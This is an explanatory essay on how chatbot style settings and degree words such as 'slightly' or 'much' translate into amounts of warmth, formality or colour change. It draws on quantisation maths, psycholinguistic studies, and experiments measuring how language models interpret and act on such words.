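$$r = \frac{\int_c^\infty s\,\varphi(s)\,ds}{1-\Phi(c)} = \frac{\varphi(c)}{1-\Phi(c)}$$

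Since *r* also equals 2*c*, only one unknown remains. The equation has no neat solution, so Max used an IBM 709 computer to find that *c* is 0.612 and *r* is 1.224. Dividing the curve's height at 0.612, which is 0.331, by the share of users above that point, which is 0.270, gives 1.22 and confirms *r*. Engineers call the result a Lloyd–Max quantiser. With this menu, 27 percent of users choose More, 27 percent choose Less and 46 percent stay at Default.

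Even a control this crude removes most of the error. The mean squared error would be 1 if every user got the default, and three options cut it to 0.19. Max also calculated that the output carries about 1.5 bits of information with three options, or one and a half yes-or-no answers.

The best response is larger if users need a stronger reason to click. If they choose More only when they want a change of at least 1.5, the best response rises to 1.94, which is the curve's height at 1.5 (0.1295) divided by the share of users above that point (0.0668). A model that still moved by 1.22 would undershoot for everyone who clicked, since they all want at least 1.5.

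Those users aren't picking the closest option, since More would suit anyone who wants a change of 1.2 much better than Default. They may not want to make the effort, or they may not know what the option does. When OpenAI launched its settings, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is* (2025) noted that it was not immediately clear how much difference each would make. If users learned that More raised warmth by 1.94, everyone who wanted a change above 0.97 would have a reason to choose it, and the best response for that larger group would be 1.50. Further rounds of adjustment would bring the best response back to 1.22. The stronger response of 1.94 is therefore right only while something keeps users who want smaller changes from choosing More.

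The calculation also assumes that the default suits the average user. Engadget linked ChatGPT's warmth setting to complaints that GPT-5 sounded less friendly than the model it replaced, while Tom's Guide wrote that ChatGPT had long tended towards enthusiasm. If the default were half a unit too cool and the cutoffs stayed the same, 46 percent of users would choose More, wanting an average change of 1.37, and 13 percent would choose Less, wanting an average change of 1.12. More should then be a bigger step than Less.

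### How OpenAI words its settings

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company was testing controls in November 2025 for how concise, warm and easy to scan ChatGPT's replies were, and how often it used emojis. The controls it launched on 19 December covered warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis, but not conciseness. Each has the same three options, but OpenAI describes their effects in quite different terms.

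| Setting | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Kinder, more sincere and friendly | Emotionally neutral, with the same length and completeness |
| Enthusiasm | More excitement, curiosity and interest | Calmer and more objective, with the same length and completeness |
| Headers and lists | More headers, lists and tables "when it helps" | Fewer formatting elements, more paragraphs |
| Emojis | "Slightly more" | Few in chatty replies, none in informational ones |

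These descriptions settle some of what the menu leaves open. "Slightly" sets an amount, so a user who picks More for emojis is asking for a small increase. On an earlier version of the page, OpenAI wrote that users could "nudge" responses in either direction, which suggested small steps for every setting. The current page omits that word.

Even "slightly" is hard to quantify. OpenAI's sample reply for More has five emojis in two sentences, and its sample for Less has none. The page has no sample for Default, so a reader can't tell whether five is slightly more than usual or much more.

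More and Less also differ in how far they move a setting. Less warmth stops at a neutral tone, short of coldness. For emojis, More adds a few, while Less removes most of them. This makes some sense, because someone who dislikes emojis may well want none, while someone who likes them rarely wants as many as possible.

OpenAI's requirement to keep the same length and completeness under Less warmth rules out sounding cooler by writing curt replies that leave things out. OpenAI doesn't attach this requirement to More warmth, and the sample replies about preparing for an interview suggest why that could matter. Both have 26 words, but the warm one uses some of them for encouragement and offers three pieces of advice, while the cool one offers five. These are only illustrations, and a real warm reply could run longer, but a user who asks for warmth probably doesn't want less advice.

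### Whether sliders would be better

The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* found three options per setting uninspiring and wrote, "I'd have preferred sliders". Max's figures support the complaint up to a point. Going from three options to five would cut the mean squared error from 0.19 to 0.08, and seven would cut it to 0.04. A slider would also restore some of the inference that a menu removes, because someone who stops at four out of five has chosen not to go to five.

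These gains depend on users knowing which position they want and on the model giving the amount they expect at each position, and neither is certain. *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (2026), which describes a system that includes physical sliders for five personality traits, warns that users can find it mentally demanding to adjust abstract traits one by one.

The reviewer also complained that ChatGPT applied the same personality to data analysis and idle chat, which sliders wouldn't fix. *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the personality people wanted from a chatbot depended on the task. If the warmth a user wants varies between chats with a standard deviation of half a unit, even a perfectly placed slider leaves a mean squared error of 0.25, which is more than the 0.19 lost by offering only three options. A model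 could therefore help more by adjusting to the conversation than a developer could by adding options to the menu.

### Why presets are harder to interpret

A preset changes several qualities of the writing at once. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's presets as combining "traits, voice, and behavior". Professional adds formal phrasing and clear structure, but also business jargon. Friendly adds warmth and light wit, along with occasional clarifying questions and a tendency to point out trade-offs. Someone who chose Friendly for its warmth may not have wanted the questions.

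Amazon builds each style for its Alexa+ assistant from five dimensions: expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humour. It made the Brief style for customers who asked for shorter replies. But Brief is also casual and direct, with little humour, so a customer who wanted short, formal answers gets short, casual ones.

When a preset changes more than one thing, that affects who chooses it. Suppose a preset makes replies two units shorter and one unit more casual, and a user wants them *x* units shorter but no more casual. The squared error is (*x* − 2)² + 1 with the preset and *x*² without it, so the preset is better only when *x* is above 1.25. The cutoff would be 1 if the preset changed only length. The unwanted casualness therefore deters some people who want slightly shorter replies. Those who still choose the preset either want much shorter replies or want casual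 ones too, and the model can't tell which from the click.

Another difficulty is that a preset's name may call up a stock character. In GeekWire's *Pick Alexa's personality*, a reporter asked Alexa how it was going. The Brief style answered "All systems operational," and the Chill style answered that all systems were in harmony. The Brief answer is short, though "Fine, thanks" would have been shorter, and it also sounds like a spaceship's computer.

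A model might exaggerate because people tend to call a writer cynical only when the cynicism stands out. Suppose cynicism is normally distributed, and people use the word only for writing more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The writing they call cynical then follows a truncated normal distribution, and its average is 1.94 standard deviations above the mean. A model that learned the word from such writing would aim for that average, when the user may want only an occasional dry remark.

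This explanation is a conjecture, and research on personas supports it only indirectly. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) warns that personas often amplify stereotypes in the source material, and that vague personas can produce inconsistent results. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that language models often stereotyped marginalised groups when asked to play their members, and that an interview-style prompt could reduce this. The finding concerns demographic groups rather than writing styles, but it suggests that a developer's wording can strengthen or weaken a stereotype. OpenAI asked for an "unapologetically nerdy" mentor in its prompt for the "Nerdy" preset, which it quotes in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). It describes Cynical with more restraint, as irreverent but not hostile.

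Users can soften a preset by combining it with the separate settings. The TechRadar reviewer chose Cynical, turned up warmth and enthusiasm, and mentioned that Christmas was a few days away. ChatGPT mocked people who promise to sort everything out in January ("Adorable optimism") and then suggested being gentler with yourself. A user who chooses this combination has shown that they want wit without coldness, which the model could not tell from the preset alone.

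OpenAI limits where presets apply. If a user with a preset asks for an email, a résumé or a social media post, ChatGPT is supposed to follow the user's instructions and the context instead, so a quirky preset shouldn't make a letter of complaint to a bank quirky.

### What usage data could settle

The share of users who click More can't show how far More should go, because the same share can arise in different ways that call for different responses. Suppose that 7 percent of users click it. If all users know about the menu and only those who want a change of at least 1.5 bother to click, the best response is a change of 1.94. If only a quarter of users know about the menu and 27 percent of them click because More is the closest option, the best response is a change of 1.22.

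Users' behavior after clicking More would help show whether the setting adds too little warmth or about the right amount. If More currently raises warmth by 1.22 but everyone who clicks it wants at least 1.5, many will go on to ask for warmer replies and few will return to Default. If 1.22 is right on average, the numbers of users doing each should be closer to equal. A developer could also give randomly chosen groups different amounts of warmth under the same label and compare how often each group switches back or asks for more. Switching back is an imperfect measure, because some users will put up with too much warmth and others will forget that they changed the setting.

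A developer could test the bell curve more directly by giving a random sample of users a slider with a live preview. Their choices would show how widely preferences vary and whether the default sits in the middle. Showing the ordinary menu to another random sample would show how many people stay at Default only because they never open the menu. For presets, the most useful evidence would be the separate adjustments people make afterwards. If many users who choose Friendly then turn down enthusiasm, they probably wanted only part of what the preset changes.

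Developers already learn from some data of this kind. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* tells users that the company uses information from their instructions to teach the model to adapt "without overdoing it". In January 2026, OpenAI also reduced how long a model reasons before it answers at the Standard and Light levels of thinking time, because it had seen that users preferred faster replies. The same update lowered the Extended level by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February. The names of the levels stayed the same. Anyone studying clicks on More would therefore need to record how much More changed the writing on the day of each click.

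## How people and language models turn degree words into amounts

How much "slightly" or "very" means depends on how people use the words, whereas a developer decides how much warmth the "More" setting adds and can change the amount at any time. Psychologists have been trying to measure the meaning of degree words since the 1950s. Their results give a rough standard for language models, which now have to turn the same words into amounts.

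### Adverbs as multipliers

Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, proposed that certain adverbs multiply the strength of the adjective that follows them. Ratings from an earlier study by Mosier fitted the idea, and Cliff (1959), in *Adverbs as Multipliers*, developed it into a law. Apart from constants that set the units, the law is:

$$v = c\,s + K$$

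Here *s* is the adjective's value on a scale from unfavourable to favourable, *c* is the adverb's multiplier, *v* is the value of the whole phrase, and *K* fixes the zero point. Nouwen, in *Vacuity in models of intensification*, lists Cliff's estimates, which include 1.078 for "good" and −1.025 for "bad". Multiplying them by some of the adverbs gives these products:

| Adverb | Multiplier | With "good" | With "bad" |
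|---|---|---|---|
| slightly | 0.555 | 0.60 | −0.57 |
| somewhat | 0.685 | 0.74 | −0.70 |
| pretty | 0.935 | 1.01 | −0.96 |
| (no adverb) | 1 | 1.08 | −1.03 |
| quite | 1.042 | 1.12 | −1.07 |
| very | 1.317 | 1.42 | −1.35 |
| extremely | 1.593 | 1.72 | −1.63 |

"Extremely" is nearly three times as strong as "slightly", and "pretty good" is a little weaker than "good". Because an adverb multiplies the adjective's value, it has little effect when that value is near zero. "Average" has a value of −0.040, and "extremely average" reaches only −0.064. If Cliff's law extends to comparatives, "slightly" in a request for a "slightly more formal" email would multiply the size of the change, with the current draft as the natural zero. This is an extrapolation, because the law concerns phrases like "slightly good".

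Some adverbs do more than multiply an adjective's strength. Nouwen points out that someone who calls Scarlett "disgustingly nice" is disgusted, while someone who calls her "terribly nice" is not terrified. On Nouwen's account, "pleasantly warm" means warm, but only to a degree that is pleasant. A user who asks for a "pleasantly informal" welcome message has therefore set an upper limit on the informality, and a model that treats "pleasantly" as "very" will make the message too informal.

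Later experiments count against exact multiplication. Wright, Gaskell and O'Muircheartaigh (1995), in *Testing the multiplicative hypothesis of intensifiers*, found that the law failed even when the same people judged phrases with and without an intensifier. When different people judge each phrase, intensifiers often have little effect. Nouwen gives an example from a 1993 survey by O'Muircheartaigh and colleagues. People who answered both questions reported being satisfied with life on 3.92 days a week and very satisfied on 2.17. People who answered only the question about being very satisfied reported 3.68 days, almost as many as the first group reported for being satisfied.

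This suggests that much of an adverb's effect comes from contrast with other wordings. If a user asks for a formal email, reads the result and then asks for a very formal one, "very" is a strong signal, though it may be a weak one in an opening request. The finding also affects how to judge language models, since researchers usually test each word in a fresh conversation. A model that treats "slightly" and "mildly" alike in such tests may be responding as people would if each of them saw only one of the words.

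### Probability words

On average, people assign fairly consistent numbers to probability words. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the numerical meanings that 20 studies had found for 52 expressions. The averages for most expressions varied only modestly across studies, even though the studies covered students, physicians and science writers and asked questions in different ways. "Possible" was an exception, because it meant distinctly different things to different people.

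Individual interpretations of a degree word vary more than group averages do. In the *Perception of Probability Words* survey, the middle half of answers ran from 65 to 75 percent for "likely" and from 5 to 10 percent for "highly unlikely". About 86 percent of the 2,091 answers ended in 0 or 5. People evidently don't attach more precise numbers to these words, so a model gains nothing by distinguishing 71 percent from 73.

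Mosteller and Youtz also found that "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70 percent, "very likely" means 85. Cliff's multiplier can't work on this scale, because 1.317 times 80 percent is 105 percent. Under the halving rule, "very" adds less as the limit gets closer, 15 points at 70 percent but only 5 at 90. Style features with a limit probably need a similar rule, since "much shorter" can remove 200 words from a 400-word email but not from a 60-word one.

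### Direction, order and size

A model can get three things right or wrong when it interprets degree words: the direction of the change, the order (stronger words should produce bigger changes), and the size people mean. Suppose users mean one step of formality by "a bit more formal", two by "more formal" and three by "much more formal". A model that adds 0.1, 2 and 9 steps would pass a test that checked only direction and order, even though its first change is much too small and its third much too large.

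*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested how 19 models turn eleven probability expressions into numbers. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do and, like people, disagreed most about "possible". But they gave negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people do. Asking for an explanation made each model more consistent with itself but less consistent with the other models, so a model's consistency is little evidence that its numbers are right.

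People and language models can use the same degree word for very different amounts. In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), people most often used "most" for 91 to 100 percent of a set. Models tuned to follow instructions most often used it for 51 to 60 percent, barely above the literal minimum of more than half. They also used "many" for a narrower range of amounts, with the middle half of cases spanning 20 percentage points, compared with 30 for people.

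*Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) explicitly separates the direction of an effect from its size. In an earlier experiment, 371 people read short dialogues in which a speaker gave either a precise figure ("The bicycle cost $500") or an approximate one ("about $500"), sometimes to an insurance agent and sometimes to a friend. They then rated how competent, likeable or pedantic the speaker seemed. Precision had ten reliable effects on the ratings. For example, precise speakers seemed more competent, especially when talking to the insurance agent.

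Mühlenbernd gave the same task to GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three matched the human direction on all ten effects. To compare their sizes, Mühlenbernd divided each effect in a model's ratings by the human effect and averaged how far the ratios were from 1. A perfect match scores 0, and an effect twice the human size counts as 1 in the average. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.39 and Claude 0.54. Gemini scored 1.48, mostly because it exaggerated the effects.

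Mühlenbernd then tried prompts based on the theory behind RSA. Asking the models to consider what the speaker might know and want lowered Claude's score to 0.31 and Gemini's to 0.85, and left GPT-4o-mini's almost unchanged. Showing them an example of reasoning about what else the speaker could have said made Claude and Gemini exaggerate more, with scores of 0.72 and 2.09. Telling a model to interpret style requests by considering the phrases a user didn't choose could therefore cause similar exaggeration. The inference from "more formal" to "not much more formal" is sound, but the model may draw it too strongly.

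### Ten words, five amounts

A model that edits a document or adjusts a setting has to act on a degree word, not just estimate what it means. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. The model controlled how imaginary architects divided their time among three tasks. Given an instruction such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation", it had to set a percentage for each task. Tabach used ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", and ran each prompt 30 times in fresh sessions at each of two levels of randomness. The study included 6,620 runs in total.

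The ten words produced only five different medians when randomness was at its minimum. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave a median of 50 percent of the time for innovation. "Drastically" and "dramatically" both gave 70 percent, and "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" gave between 60 and 70 percent. "Moderately" had the lowest median, 45 percent. Tabach suggests that the model may have interpreted the word as advice to be moderate. If so, a user who asks for a "moderately more formal" email could get a less formal one than a user who asks for "slightly more formal".

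When Tabach asked for an exact percentage, the model set exactly that percentage, so it could handle numbers. More randomness spread the answers out, but the ten words still gave only six different medians.

The instruction in these runs didn't include how much time the architects already spent on innovation. "Slightly more" has no definite result without a starting point, and 50 percent may be the answer the model gives when it doesn't have one. Tabach therefore ran a second set of prompts that stated the current share, at ten values from 0 to 89 percent. When the share was 10 percent or less, the rank correlation between the model's answers and Tabach's ranking of the words was above 0.91, compared with 0.845 in the first runs. At 0 and 5 percent, the typical answers to weak and strong words were about 40 percentage points apart.

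The differences between words shrank as the starting share rose. At 50 percent, the gap between weak and strong words was 5 points, and at 75 percent all ten words led to 80 percent. Across all starting values, the starting share accounted for 78 percent of the variation in the ranked answers and the word for 8 percent, in two separate tests. Part of that contrast arises because Tabach's main measure was the final share, and any increase from 75 percent has to end above 75, whichever word the user chose. At starting shares of 25 percent or less, the word mattered about five times as much as the starting share.

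It makes sense for degree words to produce somewhat smaller changes near a limit, as the halving rule for probability words illustrates. But a setting at 75 percent can still rise 25 points, which is enough for "slightly" and "drastically" to mean different things. A user who learned what "significantly" does to a very casual draft might be surprised by how little it does to a fairly formal one.

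The model's behaviour changed abruptly when the share was already 89 percent. "Moderately" and the four weaker words still produced small increases every time. With "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", the model never changed the share and instead replied in words, usually pointing out that the shares had to add up to 100 percent. "Dramatically" produced a change in one run out of 30 and "drastically" in 28, with a median of about 91 percent. Tabach's explanation is that "drastically" worked like "as much as possible", which the model could still satisfy, while the other strong words called for an increase too large to fit. Someone who asks for a two-sentence summary to be "significantly shorter" might also get an explanation instead of an edit, though setting a percentage is much simpler than rewriting a text.

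The experiment has no human comparison, so it can't show that the model understands these words worse than people do, who might also treat "somewhat" and "mildly" alike. Tabach also didn't test a plain request for "more time on innovation". If that had also produced 50 percent, the weak words would have had no effect of their own. The results cover only one model, one task and requests for increases.

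### How a step in the right direction can increase the error

Winn and Muresan's network learned which way "lighter" should move a colour, but not how far. *ColorRef* (Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a language model moved a colour when given a starting colour and an instruction such as "make it somewhat more red". Each colour was described by three coordinates, one for lightness, one running from green to red and one from blue to yellow.

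They first checked direction and order with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. It moved the colour the right way in 228 of 288 trials, and in all 288 when the prompt also explained what each coordinate meant. Stronger words then produced larger changes in 210 of 216 comparisons and equal changes in the other six.

But the model's steps differed greatly in size. On a larger set of colours, its typical step was about 1.1 units for "a little more red", 6.8 for "somewhat more red" and 76.3 for "much more red". The researchers treat the whole green-to-red scale as 200 units long, so "much" covered more than a third of it. The step for "much" was about 69 times as large as the one for "a little", whereas Cliff's multiplier for "extremely" is only 2.9 times the one for "slightly". The comparison is loose because Cliff's values concern adjectives, not changes, but the gap is very large. The size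 of "much" also depended on the direction of the change, ranging from about 30 units for lightness to 76 for red.

Loyola and colleagues use a short identity to explain why a step like this can do harm. Let *v* be the correction that the colour needs and *u* the change that the model makes, both as arrows in the three-dimensional colour space. The error was the length of *v* before the change and is the length of *v* − *u* after it. Expanding the square of the new error gives:

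$$\|v-u\|^2 = \|v\|^2 - 2\,v\cdot u + \|u\|^2$$

Subtracting the square of the old error leaves:

$$\|v-u\|^2 - \|v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 - 2\,v\cdot u$$

If the result is positive, the colour is now further from the target. The term *v*·*u* is positive whenever the model moves in roughly the right direction, which pulls the result down. But it grows only in proportion to the length of the step, while ‖*u*‖² grows with its square, so a long enough step always makes things worse. Since *v*·*u* equals ‖*v*‖‖*u*‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two arrows, the step reduces the error only if:

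$$\|u\| < 2\,\|v\|\cos\theta$$

A model that moves in exactly the right direction (θ = 0) can therefore go up to twice the necessary distance before the result is worse than no change. If the colour needs 24 more units of red and the model adds 76.3, the error rises from 24 to 52.3. At this step size, "much more red" helps only if the colour needs more than about 38 units.

The margin is smaller when the model moves at an angle. If θ is 60 degrees, the cosine is one half, and a step exactly as long as the correction leaves the error the same size. Edits to writing often move at an angle, because making an email more formal tends to make it longer or colder too. If the email to the landlord should become two steps more formal, making it five steps more formal and changing nothing else is worse than leaving the draft alone. If the edit also drops the request for someone to come this week, a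 smaller increase in formality is enough to make the email worse than the draft. This assumes that overshoot and undershoot are equally bad and that one distance can combine formality with everything else the user cares about.

### Choosing words to suit the model

If a model's steps are badly sized but predictable, someone who knows their sizes can choose words that produce the change they want. Loyola and colleagues measured the typical step for each phrase and direction on 32 colours. They tested two ways of choosing a phrase on 128 new starting colours, with targets 6, 12 or 24 units away. A fixed rule used "a little" for corrections below 9 units, "somewhat" for 9 to 18 and "much" for larger ones. A calibrated rule chose the phrase whose measured step was closest to the correction.

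For Qwen3-14B and corrections towards red, the typical steps imply the following results:

| Correction needed | Fixed rule | Expected result | Calibrated rule | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | "a little" | 4.9 too few | "somewhat" | 0.8 too many |
| 12 units | "somewhat" | 5.2 too few | "somewhat" | 5.2 too few |
| 24 units | "much" | 52.3 too many | "somewhat" | 17.2 too few |

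In the actual test, the calibrated rule cut Qwen's average error after one revision from 12.36 to 6.86 units. For Gemma 4 12B, a similar-sized Google model with its own set of measured steps, it fell from 11.06 to 5.89. Most of the gain came from corrections of 24 units, where the average error fell by about 18 units for both models. Revisions that made the colour worse dropped from 318 to 58 for Qwen and from 333 to 75 for Gemma, out of roughly 2,100 revisions per model.

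For many smaller corrections, both rules chose the same phrase and got the same colour, so the median improvement was zero. Calibration hardly changed how often Gemma came within five units of the target. It mainly helped Gemma avoid large overshoots.

Degree words chosen by the fixed rule were no better than none. Plain directions such as "more red" gave an average error of 11.91 for Qwen and 8.36 for Gemma. Adding the degree words made Gemma's results clearly worse, while the difference for Qwen was within the margin of error. A user who adds "much" can therefore make the result worse if the model responds with a far bigger change than the user intended.

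Choosing better among three phrases still leaves a gap between 6.8 and 76.3 units, so a user who wants 30 more units of red has to ask for "somewhat more" several times. In a smaller trial, Qwen had up to five attempts to reach each of 200 targets. It came within five units of 148 targets with plain directions and 192 with calibrated phrases. With exact numbers it reached all 200, usually at the first attempt.

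Ordinary users can't deliberately follow the calibrated rule because it requires a table of the model's steps and a known target, though they may learn a rough version with practice. A developer who wants a well-calibrated model has to change the model's steps instead, so that they fit what people mean. That would require measurements of what people mean, and *ColorRef* has none. The researchers chose the targets themselves, so the experiment shows that a typical "much" was too big for a 24-unit correction, not that people mean 24 units by it.

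### Guessing a point on a scale

Early tests comparing the pragmatic reasoning of models and people had mixed results. *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (Lipkin, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The prompt described a tug-of-war game in which the average player had a strength of 50. Codex had to translate sentences such as "Jack is strong" into code of the form "Jack's strength is above *t*". The study compared the probability Codex assigned to each threshold *t* from 0 to 100 with the thresholds that 60 people chose on a slider.

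Codex did well with "strong", "very strong" and similar phrases. It also adjusted to the comparison class, matching people on 17 of 18 sentences such as "Jack is very strong for a novice". It failed on "weak", setting the threshold too high, and on most sentences with "not". The newer models that overestimated "unlikely" and "improbable" made a similar mistake. Since Tabach tested only increases, we have less reason to trust a model's estimate of amount when a user asks for writing that is "less stiff" or "not too formal".

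*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested a much wider range of scales with a party game. A speaker sees two opposites, such as messy food and clean food, and a secret number from 0 to 100 that marks a point between them. The speaker gives a clue, and the listener guesses the number. When the target was 20, with 0 as the messiest, people given the clue "Big Mac" guessed 25.2 on average. The researchers recruited 708 people to write clues and make guesses for 50 pairs of opposites, with two targets per pair, and collected 40 guesses for each of the 100 best clues.

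As listeners, the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to human accuracy. Newer models have since replaced these four. The guesses of the best model in each family correlated above 0.9 with the average human guess. This is encouraging for style requests, although a user who types "warmer" may not have an exact number in mind, as the speakers did.

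The models were overconfident: their guesses for a clue were concentrated on a few values, while people's guesses spread over a range. A model can therefore be right about the average user and still underestimate how many users want something else. This overconfidence also helps explain why RSA calculations did little to improve the models as listeners. RSA reweights the possible answers, which changes little when a model has already put nearly all its probability on one or two of them.

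RSA helped more when the models gave the clues. The researchers had Qwen3 32B propose 32 clues and favoured those most likely to lead a simulated listener to the right number. Human listeners' guesses were off by an average of 15.48 points with the model's direct clues and 11.92 with the RSA clues. When the model also reasoned before proposing clues, the average error was 11.61. With clues written by people, it was 8.98.

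When Qwen3 32B replaced the human listeners, the ranking changed. Its average error was 6.79 points with its own best clues and 9.85 with the human ones. Developers probably face a similar risk when they use one model to judge whether another has made a text "slightly warmer", because if both models interpret "slightly" the same way, the judge's ratings won't show that users interpret it differently.

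### Short and concise

Some style words set a condition on the content as well as an amount. "Short" describes only length, but a concise text is short and still does its job. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) compared three instructions for GPT-4o-mini to describe images: "Be as concise as possible", a limit of 200 characters, and a limit equal to the average length of the captions people had written for that image. All three made the descriptions shorter. Asking for concise descriptions also made them slightly more specific, apparently because the model kept the details that set an image apart from others. Descriptions written to the 200-character limit were significantly less specific than the concise ones.

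A number therefore controls an amount more reliably than a word does, as the experiments with percentages and colours also showed, but it doesn't tell the model what to keep. Someone filling in a form with a word limit needs the number. A tenant who wants a landlord to read a whole email may do better to ask the model for a concise one, and can add a number if the result is still too long.

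## How a chosen level becomes text, and what changes with it

Once a model has determined that the tenant wants the email to the landlord to be two steps more formal, it has to write the email one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token. The email's formality comes from many of these small choices, such as "Dear" instead of "Hi", rather than from a single setting. Any method of making the email more formal therefore has to make some of the more formal choices more likely.

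An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, sort the existing methods by the point at which they intervene:

| Method | What it changes | What sets the amount | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The text the model reads | A degree word or a number | The model has to interpret the amount |
| Training | The model's weights | Labelled examples or rewards | Cost, and effects on other replies |
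| Activation steering | The model's internal activations | A multiplier | Less fluent text |
| Adjusting word probabilities | The scores for the next token | A multiplier or a fixed bonus | Needs access to the scores |

Most users can only write instructions, while developers can use all four methods and combine them. OpenAI's "Nerdy" preset, for example, had both a written prompt and its own reward in training.

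### Asking for a level from 0 to 4

Models can follow a number in the prompt fairly well, at least in that they produce more of a quality when the number is higher. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* with three open models of 11 to 14 billion parameters. They asked for humour, persuasiveness, clarity, politeness, assertiveness or formality at a level from 0 to 4, and told the models that 0 meant none of the quality and 4 meant as much as possible. The models wrote arguments, continued stories and turned data into descriptions, with 75 items for each task.

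GPT-4.1 then compared the five versions of each text in pairs, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between its ranking and the intended order. The correlation is 1 for a perfect order, 0.9 if two neighbouring levels swap places, and 0.6 if levels 1 and 3 swap places. For formality in arguments, Llama-11B scored 0.92, Gemma-12B 0.98 and Qwen-14B 0.99. Their scores for clarity were much lower, at −0.02, 0.52 and 0.65. This may be partly because people rarely ask for unclear arguments, so the models had little practice at writing them.

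A rank correlation tests the order of the levels but not the distances between them. In one published example, Llama generated an argument for better online privacy at five levels of humour. Level 0 was sober, but level 1 had internet users wearing neon signs, technology companies as nightclub bouncers, and online security compared to keeping a secret in a kindergarten. Level 2 reused the neon sign and much of the wording. The order was roughly right, but a user who wanted a touch of humour would have got far too much. This is only one example, but the degree words in *ColorRef* also produced correctly ordered steps of badly uneven size.

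The check on GPT-4.1's rankings was small. Three people each looked at six of them and gave one point for agreement and half a point for partial agreement. The rankings earned 14 of 18 possible points.

### Turning a phrase up and down

A developer with access to the model's probabilities can control the amount more directly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built a writing tool that turns a phrase such as "in a formal tone" into a slider. At each step, the tool runs the model with and without the phrase and compares the probabilities of every possible next token. The slider then multiplies the difference. If *p*₀ is a token's probability without the phrase, *p*₁ is its probability with the phrase and λ is the slider value, the new probability is:

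$$\log p_\lambda(x) = \log p_0(x) + \lambda\,\big[\log p_1(x) - \log p_0(x)\big]$$

The tool rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1 the model writes as if it had simply read the phrase. Higher values make the effect stronger than reading the phrase would.

Suppose that the email can begin only with "Hi" or "Dear". Without the phrase, the model picks "Dear" 20 percent of the time, and with it 50 percent. The odds of "Dear" against "Hi" have therefore risen from 1 to 4 to 1 to 1, which is a fourfold increase. Every further unit on the slider multiplies the odds by four again:

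| Slider value | Odds of "Dear" against "Hi" | Probability of "Dear" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% |
| 3 | 16 | 94% |

The slider strengthens some signs of formality more than others. Suppose the same phrase only doubles the odds of "failure" against "fault". At a slider value of 3, the odds of "Dear" have risen 64-fold and those of "failure" only eightfold. A high setting therefore favors the words most closely tied to the style, which can turn the style into a caricature.

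Changing the level can change the content too. The researchers published four versions of an explanation of what language models can and can't do, with playfulness ranging from none to the maximum. The plain version warns that a model may produce incorrect or biased information. All three playful versions leave this warning out, and the most playful one warns instead that a model can't fold laundry.

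### How well the sliders worked

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with putting numbers in the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7". They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with 100 real writing requests and 30 combinations of one to three qualities. GPT-5-mini rated how strongly each text showed each quality on a scale from 1 to 7. Ideally, raising the requested level by one step would raise the rating by one point. The average rise was 0.61 points with their method and 0.32 with numbers in the prompt.

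GPT-5-mini's ratings agreed only moderately with those of three of the researchers, who rated 126 of the texts. The agreement score was 0.41, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the average rises were similar, at 0.58 and 0.31 points, but the two language models may make the same errors.

The test also covered a much wider range than the slider. Its seven levels ran from λ = −10 to λ = 10 in steps of 3.33, and the effect stopped growing about one step above the neutral midpoint. Zhang and colleagues therefore limited the slider to values from 0 to 3, so all seven of its positions fall within one step of the test. The 0.61 result shows that the method has a strong effect, but not that the slider's positions are evenly spaced.

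Warmth was one of the few qualities for which numbers in the prompt worked better:

| Quality | Rise per step with numbers in the prompt | Rise per step with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Warmth | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Friendly | 0.34 | 0.10 |

This may be because chatbots already write warmly. If so, the phrase "be warm" changes few probabilities, and multiplying a small difference has little effect. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a method that works well for anger will also work for a warmth setting.

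In the user study, 12 people tried to reproduce target texts, such as an email about a changed deadline rewritten for a colleague, a manager and a client. Each person used the sliders for one task and an ordinary chat for another, both with the same model. Raters who didn't know which interface had produced a text gave it one point for each of four criteria it met. The average was 3.61 with the sliders and 3.31 with chat, a difference of about one criterion for every three texts.

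This modest gain may not come from the sliders alone, because the tool also suggested preferences, kept earlier versions and highlighted the words each slider affected. Some of the criteria concerned the recipient or the format, which don't vary by degree. The raters judged only whether a text met each criterion, so a text that was far too formal could still get full marks for formality.

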